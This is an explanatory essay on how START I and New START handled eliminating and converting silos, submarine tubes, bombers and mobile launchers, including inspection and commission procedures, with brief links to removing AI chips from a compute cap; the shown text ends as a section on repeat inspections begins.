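# Elimination and conversion of strategic weapons under START I and New START, and what the rules imply for removing AI hardware from a cap

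## What the treaties counted and why they needed rules for removal

START I and New START capped the long-range weapons that Washington and Moscow could each use to strike the other with nuclear warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on July 31, 1991, and it expired on December 5, 2009, after 15 years of implementation. The United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, on April 8, 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), New START entered into force on February 5, 2011, and both countries completed the required reductions by the deadline of February 5, 2018. The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended by at most five years, so it could not run past February 2026.

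A cap on weapons needs rules for when a weapon starts to count and when it stops counting. The rule for removal caused more trouble, because Russia later disputed how the United States had taken 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers off the New START count.

### The weapons and their launchers

Both treaties limit "strategic offensive arms" without defining the phrase. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the U.S. government's commentary for the Senate, says that "strategic" implies intercontinental range and "offensive" excludes missile defenses. Instead of defining the phrase, New START lists the systems it limits. Its Protocol, a technical text with the same legal force as the treaty, defines each system broadly enough to cover modernized replacements.

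An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers, roughly the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the continental United States and northwestern Russia. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) needs a range of only 600 kilometers to qualify, a threshold negotiators picked to leave out tactical naval weapons. A bomber counts as heavy if its type can fly more than 8,000 kilometers without refueling or carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. When the two countries signed New START, the American arsenal included Minuteman III ICBMs, Trident II SLBMs, and B-52H and B-2A bombers. Russia's bombers were the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160.

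A ballistic missile also needs a launcher, which can be an underground silo, a heavy vehicle or a tube in a submarine. New START defines a launcher as a device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch" a missile. Because of the word "intended", the definition covers a new submarine's tubes before they have held a missile. A bomber has no separate launcher, so the treaty counts the aircraft itself.

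### Why the treaties counted launchers

Launchers are large and few, and satellites can photograph many of them. Silos cannot move, submarines have to return to port, and bombers stand on airfields. Warheads are much smaller and sit inside the nose of a missile, which can look the same from outside whether it carries one or several.

START I worked around this by not counting warheads directly. Each side counted the other's silos, tubes and bombers, assumed that every operational launcher held a missile, and multiplied the count of each type by the number of warheads the two governments had agreed to attribute to it. For most missiles, that was the largest number the owner had tested on that type. Bombers could count as fewer warheads than they were able to carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20.

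The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which New START replaced, lacked such rules. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but did not define "deployed", so the two sides counted differently. The United States included bomber weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia excluded its own on the ground that no bomber was carrying them.

New START came closer to counting actual warheads. Each side declared how many warheads were on its deployed missiles. At an inspection, the hosts listed the number on every missile at the base, and the inspectors picked one missile at random to check. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day and an actual count would have been zero. The count still depended on deployed launchers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that neither treaty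 tracks or limits warheads after a state has taken them off deployed launchers.

### The limits, and what an empty tube counts for

Article II of New START sets three limits (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010), and START I had two main ones.

| What the limit covers | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
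| Warheads | 6,000, by attribution | 1,550, by declared number on missiles and one per bomber |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | No single limit | 800 |

START I and New START counted warheads differently, so the fall in the limit from 6,000 to 1,550 is only a rough guide to how far the arsenals shrank. START I also had sublimits, such as 1,540 warheads on the heaviest ICBMs. New START dropped these and let each country choose its own mix of weapons.

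New START defines "deployed" narrowly. A deployed launcher is one that contains a missile, apart from launchers for testing, training or space launches, and a deployed missile is one in a deployed launcher. A launcher without a missile is non-deployed. A bomber equipped for nuclear weapons is deployed unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production facility.

Suppose a submarine has 20 tubes, and each holds a missile with four warheads. The boat adds 20 to its owner's total under the limit of 700, 80 under the limit of 1,550 and 20 under the limit of 800. If the navy then unloads every missile for maintenance, the boat's contribution to both deployed totals drops to zero, and the owner has five days to notify the other side. Emptying the tubes does not lower the total under the limit of 800, because all 20 tubes still count toward it.

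START I was stricter. Under Article III of the treaty, in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile whether or not one was inside, so removing the missile did not lower the count. The United States removed the missiles from 100 silos, 50 by 2005 and 50 by 2008, but left the silos standing, and all 100 still counted. It also refitted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Because the missile compartments were still in place, the Congressional Research Service notes, each submarine counted as 24 ballistic missiles with eight warheads apiece. Together the four counted as 96 ballistic missiles and 768 warheads that they no longer carried.

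New START counts empty launchers because a state could use them for "breakout", the diplomatic term for a sudden expansion past a treaty's limits. A state with stocks of empty launchers and spare missiles could turn them into deployed weapons by loading the missiles. The treaty does not limit the number of spare missiles. It only requires that each have its own identifying number and be at a declared facility or in transit between declared facilities for up to 30 days. The negotiators added the limit of 800 during the talks to hold down the number of launchers and bombers available for breakout.

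### Elimination and conversion

Weapons start to count at a definite moment. Under New START, a silo counts once its owner first installs and closes the door, a submarine's tubes count once the boat is launched, and a bomber counts once its finished airframe first leaves the assembly building. Removal is less simple because each launcher removed makes room under the cap for another. A state therefore has a motive to claim removals it could later undo, and the other state has reason to doubt them.

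Both treaties therefore treat a launcher or bomber as accountable, meaning it counts against the numerical limits, until its owner has carried out an agreed procedure. There are two main kinds of procedure.

Elimination makes the weapon inoperable, so that it can no longer serve as a strategic offensive arm, and the treaty then stops covering it. Conversion leaves the platform in use but alters it so that it can no longer do the limited job. A converted submarine tube cannot launch a ballistic missile, though the submarine still sails, and a converted bomber cannot deliver nuclear weapons, though it still flies with conventional ones. Under New START the owner may use the converted item for any purpose consistent with the treaty. Reconversion is the reverse step, in which the owner restores the former capability. (Both treaties also use "conversion" for refitting a launcher to fire a different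 type of ballistic missile. Such a launcher stays on the count.)

The rules for missiles are looser than those for launchers. New START allows missiles to be eliminated but not converted. START I let the owner choose how to eliminate its SLBMs and silo-based ICBMs, as long as the missiles could no longer be used for their original purpose. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of START I explains that a fixed procedure was less necessary because these missiles faced no numerical limit outside a launcher.

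### How the other side checks

New START gave each country four ways to learn whether a removal had taken place.

The cheapest way to verify compliance is national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite. Article X bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites or concealing anything from them in a way that impedes verification, but it allows weather shelters and ordinary cover at ICBM bases.

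A notification is a formal message from one government to the other through permanently linked offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The two countries kept a shared database of the number, type and location of their weapons, which they updated every six months, and they reported most changes within five days. A state that eliminated or converted a weapon had to notify the other side when it began, name the procedure, and notify again when it finished.

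On-site inspections let teams of up to ten experts from one side inspect the other side's sites. Type One inspections, up to ten a year, took place at bases with deployed weapons. Type Two inspections, up to eight a year, covered other sites and non-deployed weapons, and inspectors used them to confirm eliminations and conversions.

An exhibition was a one-time showing of the first converted weapon of a given type. The country that converted it had to invite the other side to see the features that distinguished it from an unconverted one. Inspectors could then look for those features on later items of that type, and check them again afterwards for signs of reconversion.

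How much each of these methods matters depends on whether the weapon is eliminated or converted. Satellites can see that a bomber's wing has been cut off, but a converted bomber may look no different from above. New START requires the differences to be "distinguishable", which the U.S. commentary takes to mean that inspectors must be able to see them on the ground. The owner does not have to make them visible to satellites. So where a state converts a weapon and keeps the platform, the other state may have to rely on repeated access to it.

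### The two commissions

Standing bodies of diplomats and technical experts handled questions about these rules. Article XV of START I set up the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), and a separate *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* (U.S. Department of State) governed its work. The treaty left some matters for the commission to settle later, including the procedures for converting mobile launchers from one type of missile to another. Much of the work was minor. For example, the U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement on Designations for Parking Sites* (1991) records that, less than five months after the signing, the delegations in Geneva agreed on how to read a reference to parking sites in the treaty's data annex.

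New START replaced the JCIC with the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The two governments could use it to adjust the Protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect their substantive rights or obligations. A side that found the other's distinguishing features unconvincing could raise this in the BCC.

The BCC had two members and no outside judge, so a disagreement could stay open as long as either held out. According to the U.S. commentary, if one country deploys a new kind of long-range weapon that it says the treaty does not cover, and the other objects, the first must try to resolve the question in the BCC but does not have to hold back the weapon in the meantime.

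The treaties had to settle what a state must do to a weapon, and whom it must satisfy, before the weapon stops counting. A compute cap would raise the same question. Such a cap is an agreed limit on the computation, or on the AI chips (processors built for training or running large AI models), that a party may use. A party that said it had scrapped some chips or moved them to other work would have to give the others reason to believe that those chips had left the total and would not return.

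## The case for visible destruction: START I's elimination procedures

Under START I, a launcher or bomber normally stopped counting toward the treaty's limits only after its owner had destroyed it where the other side could see. The rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow together with the treaty. Much of the protocol specifies how deep to dig, where to cut and how many days to leave the wreckage in the open, but it gives few reasons. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items* supplies many of them, but it is only the American account of terms both countries had agreed to.

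### Silos

A silo cannot be moved, so its owner had to destroy it in place. The owner first gave 30 days' notice to help the other side watch by satellite. The owner then moved all missiles, shipping containers and support equipment at least 1,000 meters away, because clutter around the silo would have made the images harder to interpret.

After opening or removing the silo door, the owner had 180 days to remove or destroy the door and wreck both the headworks (the structure at the top of the shaft) and the silo itself. The owner could either dig the silo out to a depth of at least eight meters or blow it up to a depth of at least six. START I counted the silo as holding a deployed missile until the excavation or explosion was complete, even though the missile had to be a kilometer away.

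The owner could fill what remained of the shaft up to the floor of the crater and smooth the crater's sides for safety, but had to leave the crater open for another 90 days. A silo could therefore be visible to satellites for up to 270 days, from the opening of its door until the owner began filling the crater.

START I gave no right to inspect any of this on the ground. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the negotiators saw no need for inspectors because satellites could follow the whole process. Neither document explains why the depths are eight and six meters, but an owner that wanted to use the site again would have had to excavate and rebuild the top of the shaft in the open.

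The depth rule did not apply to silos used only for training. These usually stood close to buildings, where deep digging or blasting was dangerous, and could hold only a training model of a missile.

### Submarine tubes

A submarine tube is harder to eliminate because it is part of a ship that the owner may want to keep. The owner brought the submarine to a declared facility, emptied every tube and opened or removed the hatches. All the tubes still counted until the owner had removed all the hatches and their fairings, the part of the submarine's superstructure over the missile section.

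That left the tubes in place, and the owner then had to finish the elimination in one of two ways. It could cut the entire missile section out of the submarine within 270 days of the start. Or it could take up to 180 days to cut out the tubes along with their reinforcement, the hull liners, the circular ribs between the tubes, and every portion of the inner hull, outer hull and superstructure that the tubes passed through. It then had to cut each tube in half and leave the halves in the open near the submarine.

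A shipyard that kept the ribs could have used them as the frame for a new set of tubes. A submarine taken apart by the second method therefore had to stay in view for at least ten days after the owner reported finishing the work. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that this was to stop the owner from keeping ribs or starting to rebuild the compartment before the period ended. American negotiators also obtained an assurance that the Soviet Union would cut the hull well outside the outermost tubes.

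The owner could then close the gap with a new section and send the submarine back to sea, provided it looked different from a ballistic missile submarine in satellite images and had no vertical tubes wide enough for the owner's smallest SLBM. The width limit let a navy convert an old ballistic missile submarine into a cruise missile submarine but kept the submarine from carrying ballistic missiles again.

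The tubes therefore came off the count well before the owner had destroyed them. New START later required little more than this halfway step. According to the Congressional Research Service, removing the hatches, the fairings and, if applicable, the gas generators (the devices that make the pressure to eject a missile) was enough to eliminate a tube.

### Heavy bombers

The owner brought a bomber to a declared facility and could strip out the engines and other equipment, apart from whatever inspectors needed to identify the aircraft. It then cut off the tail section, with its tail surfaces, at a place "obviously not an assembly joint". This cut began the elimination and took the bomber off the count. The owner then had 60 days to separate the wings from the fuselage, and then cut the remaining fuselage in two through the area where the wings had been attached.

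An assembly joint is where the factory joined two sections of the aircraft. An owner could put a bomber back together if it had been taken apart at these joints, but pieces cut through solid structure are not designed to be rejoined. The rules made an exception for the wings, which the owner could remove "at any location by any method", including at the joint. The last cut seems to make up for this, because it went through the part of the fuselage where the wings would have had to be reattached.

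Because a bomber came off the count at the first cut, an owner could have cut the tails off many aircraft, claimed the reductions and then stopped. The 60-day deadline for finishing the destruction was there to prevent this. Afterward, the remains had to lie at the site in view of satellites for 90 days, or until the other side had inspected them.

Inspectors checked which type of bomber was being eliminated. Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads (eight for Soviet ones) and other nuclear bombers as only one, so a state could have gained by cutting up one of the others and reporting it as a cruise-missile bomber. The other side could send inspectors to confirm the type of a cruise-missile bomber before the first cut, and to examine the wreck of any other bomber. Inspectors did not stay for the cutting because it took too long, and satellites could follow it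 once someone had identified the aircraft.

The elimination procedure depended on the aircraft's shape. The B-2 is a flying wing with no tail to cut off, so the two governments agreed not to eliminate any such bomber until the JCIC had settled on a method.

### Mobile missiles and their launchers

Missile launchers on trucks and railcars can be hidden, so a satellite image of one wrecked launcher doesn't show how many others there are. START I limited each side to 250 non-deployed mobile missiles and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. It also required the owner to destroy missiles and launchers in front of foreign inspectors.

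To eliminate a missile, the owner first removed the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads through the atmosphere. START I placed no further restriction on the reentry vehicles or the warheads inside them. Inspectors then measured the missile to confirm its type and read its identifying number. This could be difficult with Soviet mobile missiles, which sat inside sealed launch canisters. Soviet negotiators argued that the solid fuel was dangerous outside the canister's controlled environment, and they insisted on principle that missile and canister were inseparable. As a compromise, inspectors who could not identify a missile could ask for another way to do so, such as looking through a maintenance hatch or, if necessary, having the missile removed from its canister.

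The owner then blew up or burned any stages that still held solid fuel. It also had to crush, flatten, cut in half or blow up the nozzles, the motor cases, the front section and the mechanism that releases the warheads. It destroyed the canister too, and if it chose to cut a one-piece canister into three, it had to take at least 1.5 meters off each end. The missile came off the count only when the owner had finished these procedures or fired the missile in a flight test. The inspectors signed a report of what they had seen, and officials in the capitals decided afterward whether the other side had complied.

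The rules for road-mobile launchers are the clearest example of a past evasion influencing where a cut had to be made. The owner had to remove the mechanism that raises the missile and cut its frame in half, away from the assembly joints. The mountings also had to be cut off and halved. The owner then had to cut at least 0.78 meters off the back of the vehicle, behind the rear axle, and cut that piece in two. Nothing that lengthened the chassis could ever be attached again. According to the Congressional Research Service, the purpose of the shortening was to make the vehicle too short to carry a mobile ICBM.

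The ban on reattachment came from experience with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. After the Soviets had eliminated launchers for one of these missiles, the SS-23, they welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. The rules let owners keep the vehicles because the Soviet Union wanted to put its military trucks to economic use, but owners had to cut railcars in half. A road or rail launcher stopped counting toward the treaty's limits when the owner had completed every step.

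Visible destruction did not prevent all disputes. The American MX missile, also called Peacekeeper, stood in silos, but the two countries treated it as a mobile ICBM under START I, so the rules for mobile missiles applied. In a January 2001 news item reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *START-1 Strategic Arms Reduction Talks*, Aleksandr Yakovenko of the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of breaking the treaty by destroying only the first stage of the MX instead of the whole missile. A photograph of a destroyed first stage could not have settled the dispute, because Russia objected to how much of the missile the United States had destroyed.

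### Disabled weapons stayed on the books

START I let a state convert a bomber instead of cutting it up. To stop a bomber from carrying long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the owner modified the weapons bays so that they could not hold the missiles, and removed or modified the attachment points under the wings and body. To make a bomber non-nuclear, the owner made the same kinds of changes to rule out all nuclear weapons. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* specifies the result, a bomber "incapable of carrying" the weapons, and leaves the engineering to the owner.

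Afterward the owner could not fly the aircraft and had to move it directly to a viewing site, where the other side had 20 days to inspect it. The rule against flying presumably ensured that inspectors saw the aircraft as the workshop had left it. The bomber changed category when the inspection ended, or after the 20 days if nobody came.

Converting a heavy bomber reduced what it counted for under START I's main limits, but the aircraft remained subject to whatever limits the treaty set for its new category. A bomber that had carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles could become one equipped for other nuclear weapons, and count as one warhead instead of ten. It could also become a non-nuclear bomber, a trainer or a "former heavy bomber". The Congressional Research Service describes conversion to a non-nuclear role as removing the bomber from accountability, which is looser than the Protocol.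 The usual way to remove even a former heavy bomber from the treaty was to cut it up, as with any other heavy bomber.

Conversion in the other direction was much easier. A state could equip an ordinary nuclear bomber for long-range cruise missiles without a set procedure or an inspection, as long as the aircraft had not carried them before. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that "there is no cheating scenario that makes sense" when a state raises its own count.

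A state could put a missile, launcher or bomber on static display after making it "inoperable and unusable", and the Protocol did not prescribe how. The other side had 30 days to inspect the item, which then counted toward a separate limit on displays. A state that took an item off display had to destroy it by the normal procedure. A state could also convert a bomber into a ground trainer by removing a third of each wing or the whole vertical tail fin, and ground trainers had their own limit.

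START I therefore allowed disabled weapons, as long as they stayed in a category that the treaty still limited. To remove a retired weapon from the treaty altogether, a state had to destroy it. Apart from flight tests, the main exception was accidental loss, for which the owner's report was enough. A weapon damaged beyond repair still had to go through the full procedure.

### What the two sides destroyed

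The B-52s at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona show how the bomber rules worked in practice. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*, Air Force officials authorized the destruction of 365 of them on June 24, 1993, and work began that August. A 120-foot crane dropped a 13,000-pound steel blade on each aircraft. Four cuts severed the wings and left the fuselage in three pieces, as the Protocol required.

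The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Air Force Turns B-52 Bombers Into Scrap Metal* (1994) gives an eyewitness account of the destruction of two of the aircraft. Crews took about 300 hours to prepare each one, removing the engines, reusable parts, hazardous fluids and radioactive material. Cutting one of the bombers into the required pieces took seven drops of the blade. The treaty allowed 60 days after the first cut, but the crew finished in a day. The wrecks then lay in the desert for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them, and the Air Force sold each one as scrap for about $20,000.

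By September 1994 the crews had destroyed 177 bombers, at about three a week, and another 188 were waiting. START I did not enter into force until December 5, 1994, so the United States had cut up nearly half of these aircraft before the treaty required it to. It gave up little by doing so, because the Air Force had parked many of them in the desert years earlier as obsolete.

The United States funded much of the destruction in the former Soviet Union through the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives totals up to May 31, 2013.

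| Weapon | In the former Soviet Union around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Heavy bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine tubes | 728 | 492 | 68% |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |

These totals run more than three years past the end of START I, so some of the later eliminations fell under New START's rules. The silos and bombers were probably eliminated early, because an older tally in the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program* already lists the same 498 silos and 155 bombers, with 476 submarine tubes and 156 mobile launchers.

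Both countries met START I's final limits on time. *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the United States had eliminated 54 percent of the warheads it had to remove by October 1996. The State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) gives December 5, 2001 as the completion date and puts the cut at some 30 to 40 percent since 1994. Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* measures from September 1990 and puts it at more than 40 percent, with over 4,000 strategic warheads decommissioned. These figures cover more than physical destruction, since START I also let a state lower its count by taking warheads off missiles it kept.

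### Cheap to check, slow to undo

The argument for visible destruction is that the other state can confirm it by looking at the wreckage. A state that photographs a crater eight meters deep, or a bomber in five pieces, does not have to trust the owner's description or keep coming back. The two countries did nearly all their checking of silos and submarine tubes with satellites they already operated. They sent inspectors mainly when a photograph could not identify the object, for example when they needed to confirm a bomber's type or identify a missile inside its canister.

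The method also made cheating slow. Restoring a silo would have meant building most of a new one, and restoring submarine tubes would have required a new missile section. Neither the Protocol nor the commentary estimates how long this would take. The claim rests on the work being heavy construction at places the other side already knew to watch. It is weakest for road-mobile launchers, because a usable vehicle survived and the welding of the SS-23 vehicles had already shown what an owner might do with one.

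START I also required a state to destroy only part of a weapon. The state could keep the missile from a demolished silo or submarine as a spare, and it never had to dismantle a warhead. A state that fully complied could therefore still have the missile and its warheads in storage and lack only a launcher. This approach makes sense if launchers take the longest to replace, which is plausible for silos and submarines. It is less plausible for trucks, which may be one reason START I required the destruction of mobile missiles too.

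Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, later endorsed the idea behind such procedures. Their 2000 review conference agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament, the fifth of which was that the principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament and related arms reductions. The conference set no test for irreversibility. Destroyed weapons can be rebuilt with enough time and money, so "irreversible" has to mean something like "very slow and expensive to reverse". START I's craters and severed hulls meet that description more easily than most alternatives.

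### The complaint about cost

In July 2009 Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, who set the terms for New START, agreed that the new treaty's provisions should be "adapted, simplified, and made less costly, as appropriate" compared with START I. This applied to eliminations as well as to data exchanges, notifications and inspections.

Part of the burden was labor. Preparing all 365 B-52s, at 300 hours each, would have taken about 110,000 hours, and the scrap would have brought in about $7.3 million. This was a minor inconvenience, since the Air Force no longer wanted the aircraft.

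The burden was much greater when the owner wanted to keep the platform. The Congressional Research Service observes that under START I the United States "had to essentially destroy an entire submarine" to take its tubes off the count. The United States often left the weapon on the count instead, as it did with the 100 empty silos, the four refitted Trident submarines and the B-1 bombers. The B-1s no longer carried nuclear weapons, but the United States never converted them under START I's rules, so each continued to count as one delivery vehicle and one warhead.

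In testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Pentagon official James Miller told a senator that New START would get rid of these "phantom strategic delivery vehicles", which START I still counted although they had no nuclear mission. The silos and Trident tubes alone came to 196. START I's limit of 1,600 had room for that many, but under New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers they would have taken up about a quarter of the American allowance. A rule that made removal expensive therefore became harder to accept as the caps fell.

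Negotiators had been moving away from compulsory destruction before New START. START II, which the two countries signed in 1993 but which never took effect, would have let Russia keep 90 silos built for the large SS-18 missile by converting them for the single-warhead SS-25, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-10*. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no elimination procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. New START brought back procedures but made them less demanding, and it let the owner devise its own method for silos and bombers.

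## The case for disabling weapons and inspecting them afterwards: New START's procedures

New START let a state remove a weapon from the treaty count by disabling it, provided the other side could check the result. The evidence of a reduction was often a working submarine or aircraft with a few parts changed, rather than the wreckage that was usual under START I. Foreign inspectors had a right to examine the changed parts, in some cases year after year.

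The fullest argument for this approach is in the U.S. commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The Obama administration wrote it for the Senate when the president was seeking consent to the treaty (White House, *Letter of Transmittal*, 2010), so it is an advocate's account, but it covers the removal rules paragraph by paragraph.

### Part Three of the Protocol

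Under Article III of New START (U.S. Department of State text), weapons cease to be subject to the treaty in accordance with Parts Three and Four of the Protocol. Part Three (U.S. Department of Defense copy) governs "conversion, elimination, or other means for removal from accountability", and Part Four covers notifications.

Part Three requires the owner to eliminate weapons by "rendering them inoperable". START I had already used the phrase for silo-based and submarine missiles, according to its *Article-by-Article Analysis*. New START made it the general standard and applied it to the launchers and bombers that START I had required owners to dig out or cut up.

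Conversion must make a launcher incapable of employing ballistic missiles, or a bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons, and the owner must carry it out "so that the other Party can confirm the results". An effective modification that inspectors could not recognize would not qualify. Neither requirement sets a minimum time or cost for reversing a conversion, and the two governments later disagreed about whether the text implied one.

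New START's conversion rules also covered more types of weapons than START I's. START I's *Conversion or Elimination Protocol* has a section on converting heavy bombers but none on converting silos or submarine tubes, and a converted bomber only moved to another category that the treaty still regulated. Under New START, a converted tube or bomber no longer counted toward any of the three limits. Article V barred both countries from putting missile defense interceptors into ICBM or SLBM launchers, except for five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that the United States had already converted for interceptors.

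Because the standard depended on what a weapon could still do, the owner sometimes had to do nothing. A weapon lost in an accident or disabled beyond repair already met the test for elimination, and the commentary includes weapons that would be impractically expensive to repair. To put a bomber on static display or turn it into a ground trainer, the owner only had to make it inoperable first.

The two governments also agreed to apply parts of the treaty from the day they signed it, ten months before it entered into force. During that period neither had to convert or eliminate anything. If one chose to, it had to follow Part Three, but it did not have to notify the other or leave the remains in view of satellites. This left a gap for eliminations, because a scrapyard could have cleared away the pieces before the other side was entitled to look. It mattered less for conversions, because the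 converted aircraft or submarine would still be there to inspect.

### The procedures beside START I's

The Congressional Research Service calls New START's procedures "far less demanding" than START I's. The table sets out the main ones.

| Weapon | Elimination under START I | Elimination under New START | Conversion under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silo | Dig out to eight meters or blow up to six | The same, or fill completely with debris and earth or gravel, or the owner's own procedure | Refitting for another type of ICBM, which leaves the silo on the count |
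| Submarine tube | Cut out the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes with the surrounding hull and halve them | Remove all the hatches, their fairings and any gas generators | Narrow or shorten the tube, remove critical components such as gas generators, or the owner's own procedure |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail section, or cut the fuselage in two | Modify the weapons bays and external attachments, modify all launcher assemblies, or the owner's own procedure |

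New START required less destruction of silos than START I but allowed more inspection. Inspectors could visit a demolished silo within 30 days after the owner reported finishing the work, and the owner had to leave the site ungraded for 60 days or until the inspection was over. The treaty allowed owners to eliminate silos by filling them with gravel. In March 2011, the US Air Force Global Strike Command began preparing to do this to silos that had stood empty for years, and it planned to finish by 2017. A crew could presumably dig the gravel out more easily than it could rebuild the top of a shaft, but it would have to do so at a site the other side already knew about.

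New START required only one cut to eliminate a bomber, where START I had required several, but the cut had to be obviously away from any assembly joint. Each of the three permitted cuts removes or destroys what the commentary calls one of the "basic elements of flight". The result was confirmed by satellite alone, and the pieces had to lie in the open for 60 days, down from 90 under START I.

New START's conversion rules for bombers used slightly broader language than START I's. START I referred to "external attachment joints", the points where a pylon (the mount that holds a weapon under the wing or body) meets the aircraft. New START referred to "external attachments", so an owner could alter other parts of the mounting without altering the joint.

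The two procedures for submarine tubes suited different ships. To eliminate tubes, the owner removed every hatch on the submarine, which makes sense mainly for a boat about to be retired. The owner then had to keep the submarine visible to satellites for 60 days, and notify the other side if it moved the boat elsewhere for scrapping and again when the scrapping was complete. Conversion was for a submarine that would go back to sea, and the owner could convert all or only some of its tubes. The Congressional Research Service describes both outcomes as results of removing hatches, but the commentary treats elimination and conversion as separate procedures.

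The rules for mobile launchers became much looser too. The owner still had to cut the erector, the leveling supports and their mountings off the vehicle and remove the launch equipment. It no longer had to cut the erector's frame in half or shorten the chassis, and if it kept the truck at a declared facility, it only had to repaint it so that satellites could tell it apart from a working launcher. This was a considerable concession, because some Soviet vehicles cut under the INF Treaty had later had their missing sections restored.

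For solid-fueled missiles, New START adopted something close to the method that prompted Russia's 2001 complaint about the MX. To eliminate such a missile, the owner now only had to blow up the first-stage motor. It could instead burn out the propellant and then cut the empty motor case in two or make a hole in it at least a meter across, or wash out the propellant and then crush, flatten or halve the case. The change was consistent with New START's counting rules, which treat the first stage as the missile whenever a country stores and moves its missiles in stages, as the United States did with all of its types.

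### Procedures the owner devised itself

The last option in several cells of the table gave the owner the most freedom. A state could develop its own method for eliminating a silo or converting a tube or bomber, and begin using that method without the other side's approval.

The owner had to describe the new procedure in a notification within five days of starting work. If the other side had a question, the two governments discussed it in the BCC, where the owner had to demonstrate the procedure. The demonstration could consist of descriptions, diagrams, drawings and photographs, or a visit if both sides agreed to one. The owner could keep working during the discussion. The BCC then recorded the procedure, and the owner could reuse it on other items of the same type. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the other side could ask for a demonstration but had no right to reject the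 method.

The commentary gives planning and new technology as the reasons for this freedom. While the treaty was in force, engineers might find better ways to disable a launcher. With a fixed list, each new method would have required a change to the Protocol.

An owner could not choose its own procedures for eliminating submarine tubes, mobile launchers or solid-fueled missiles. The commentary does not explain why, but verification may be part of the reason. For launchers and bombers, whenever the owner could choose its own method, the other side also had 30 days in which to inspect on site. Where satellites alone confirmed an elimination, as with submarine tubes and bombers, the Protocol specified the steps in advance so that analysts knew what to look for in photographs.

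### One submarine tube, from notice to removal

Under New START, a country that planned to disable one missile tube on a submarine staying in service had to notify the other side in advance. Within the first 20 days of each calendar year, it had to send the numbers and types of weapons it planned to convert or eliminate that year. It also had to send a notice of intent at least 30 days before work on the tube began.

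The work would normally take place in a shipyard, where the other side could not follow it closely. The two governments had agreed not to inspect shipyards because the yards could not adequately protect sensitive equipment during a visit, and because they judged that satellites could generally keep track of submarines. While a submarine was in conversion or overhaul, the treaty database still listed it at its home base. Within five days of starting the work, the navy had to send a second notice naming the procedure, such as narrowing the tube. It had to send a third within five days of finishing.

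The submarine then had to be available at a submarine base for 30 days. During that time the other side could, if it chose, use one of its eight annual Type Two inspections to confirm the conversion. The inspection could last up to 12 hours, and the team could inspect only the converted tubes.

If this was the first converted tube of its type, the navy also had to hold an exhibition. If the submarine still carried ballistic missiles, the navy had to show both a converted tube and an unconverted one. If the navy had devised its own procedure, it had to hold the exhibition in addition to any demonstration in the BCC.

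According to the commentary, an individual weapon stopped being subject to the treaty "through conversion or elimination, and notification thereof". Its discussion of Part Three adds that the owner could put a converted item to other uses after completing the procedures and after "confirmation of the completion of conversion", but does not specify there who had to confirm it. Apart from the conversion or elimination work itself, the process took at most 65 days: 30 days' notice, up to five days to report completion and 30 days for inspection.

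Bombers followed nearly the same timetable. The main difference was that the owner could not fly the aircraft after the work and had to move it to a viewing site. START I had the same requirements, but New START extended the time the aircraft stayed available there from 20 days to 30.

### Checking again in later years

The first inspection could not show that a weapon would stay disabled. New START dealt with this in a set of agreed statements, short texts in Part Nine of the Protocol that are as binding as the rest of it.

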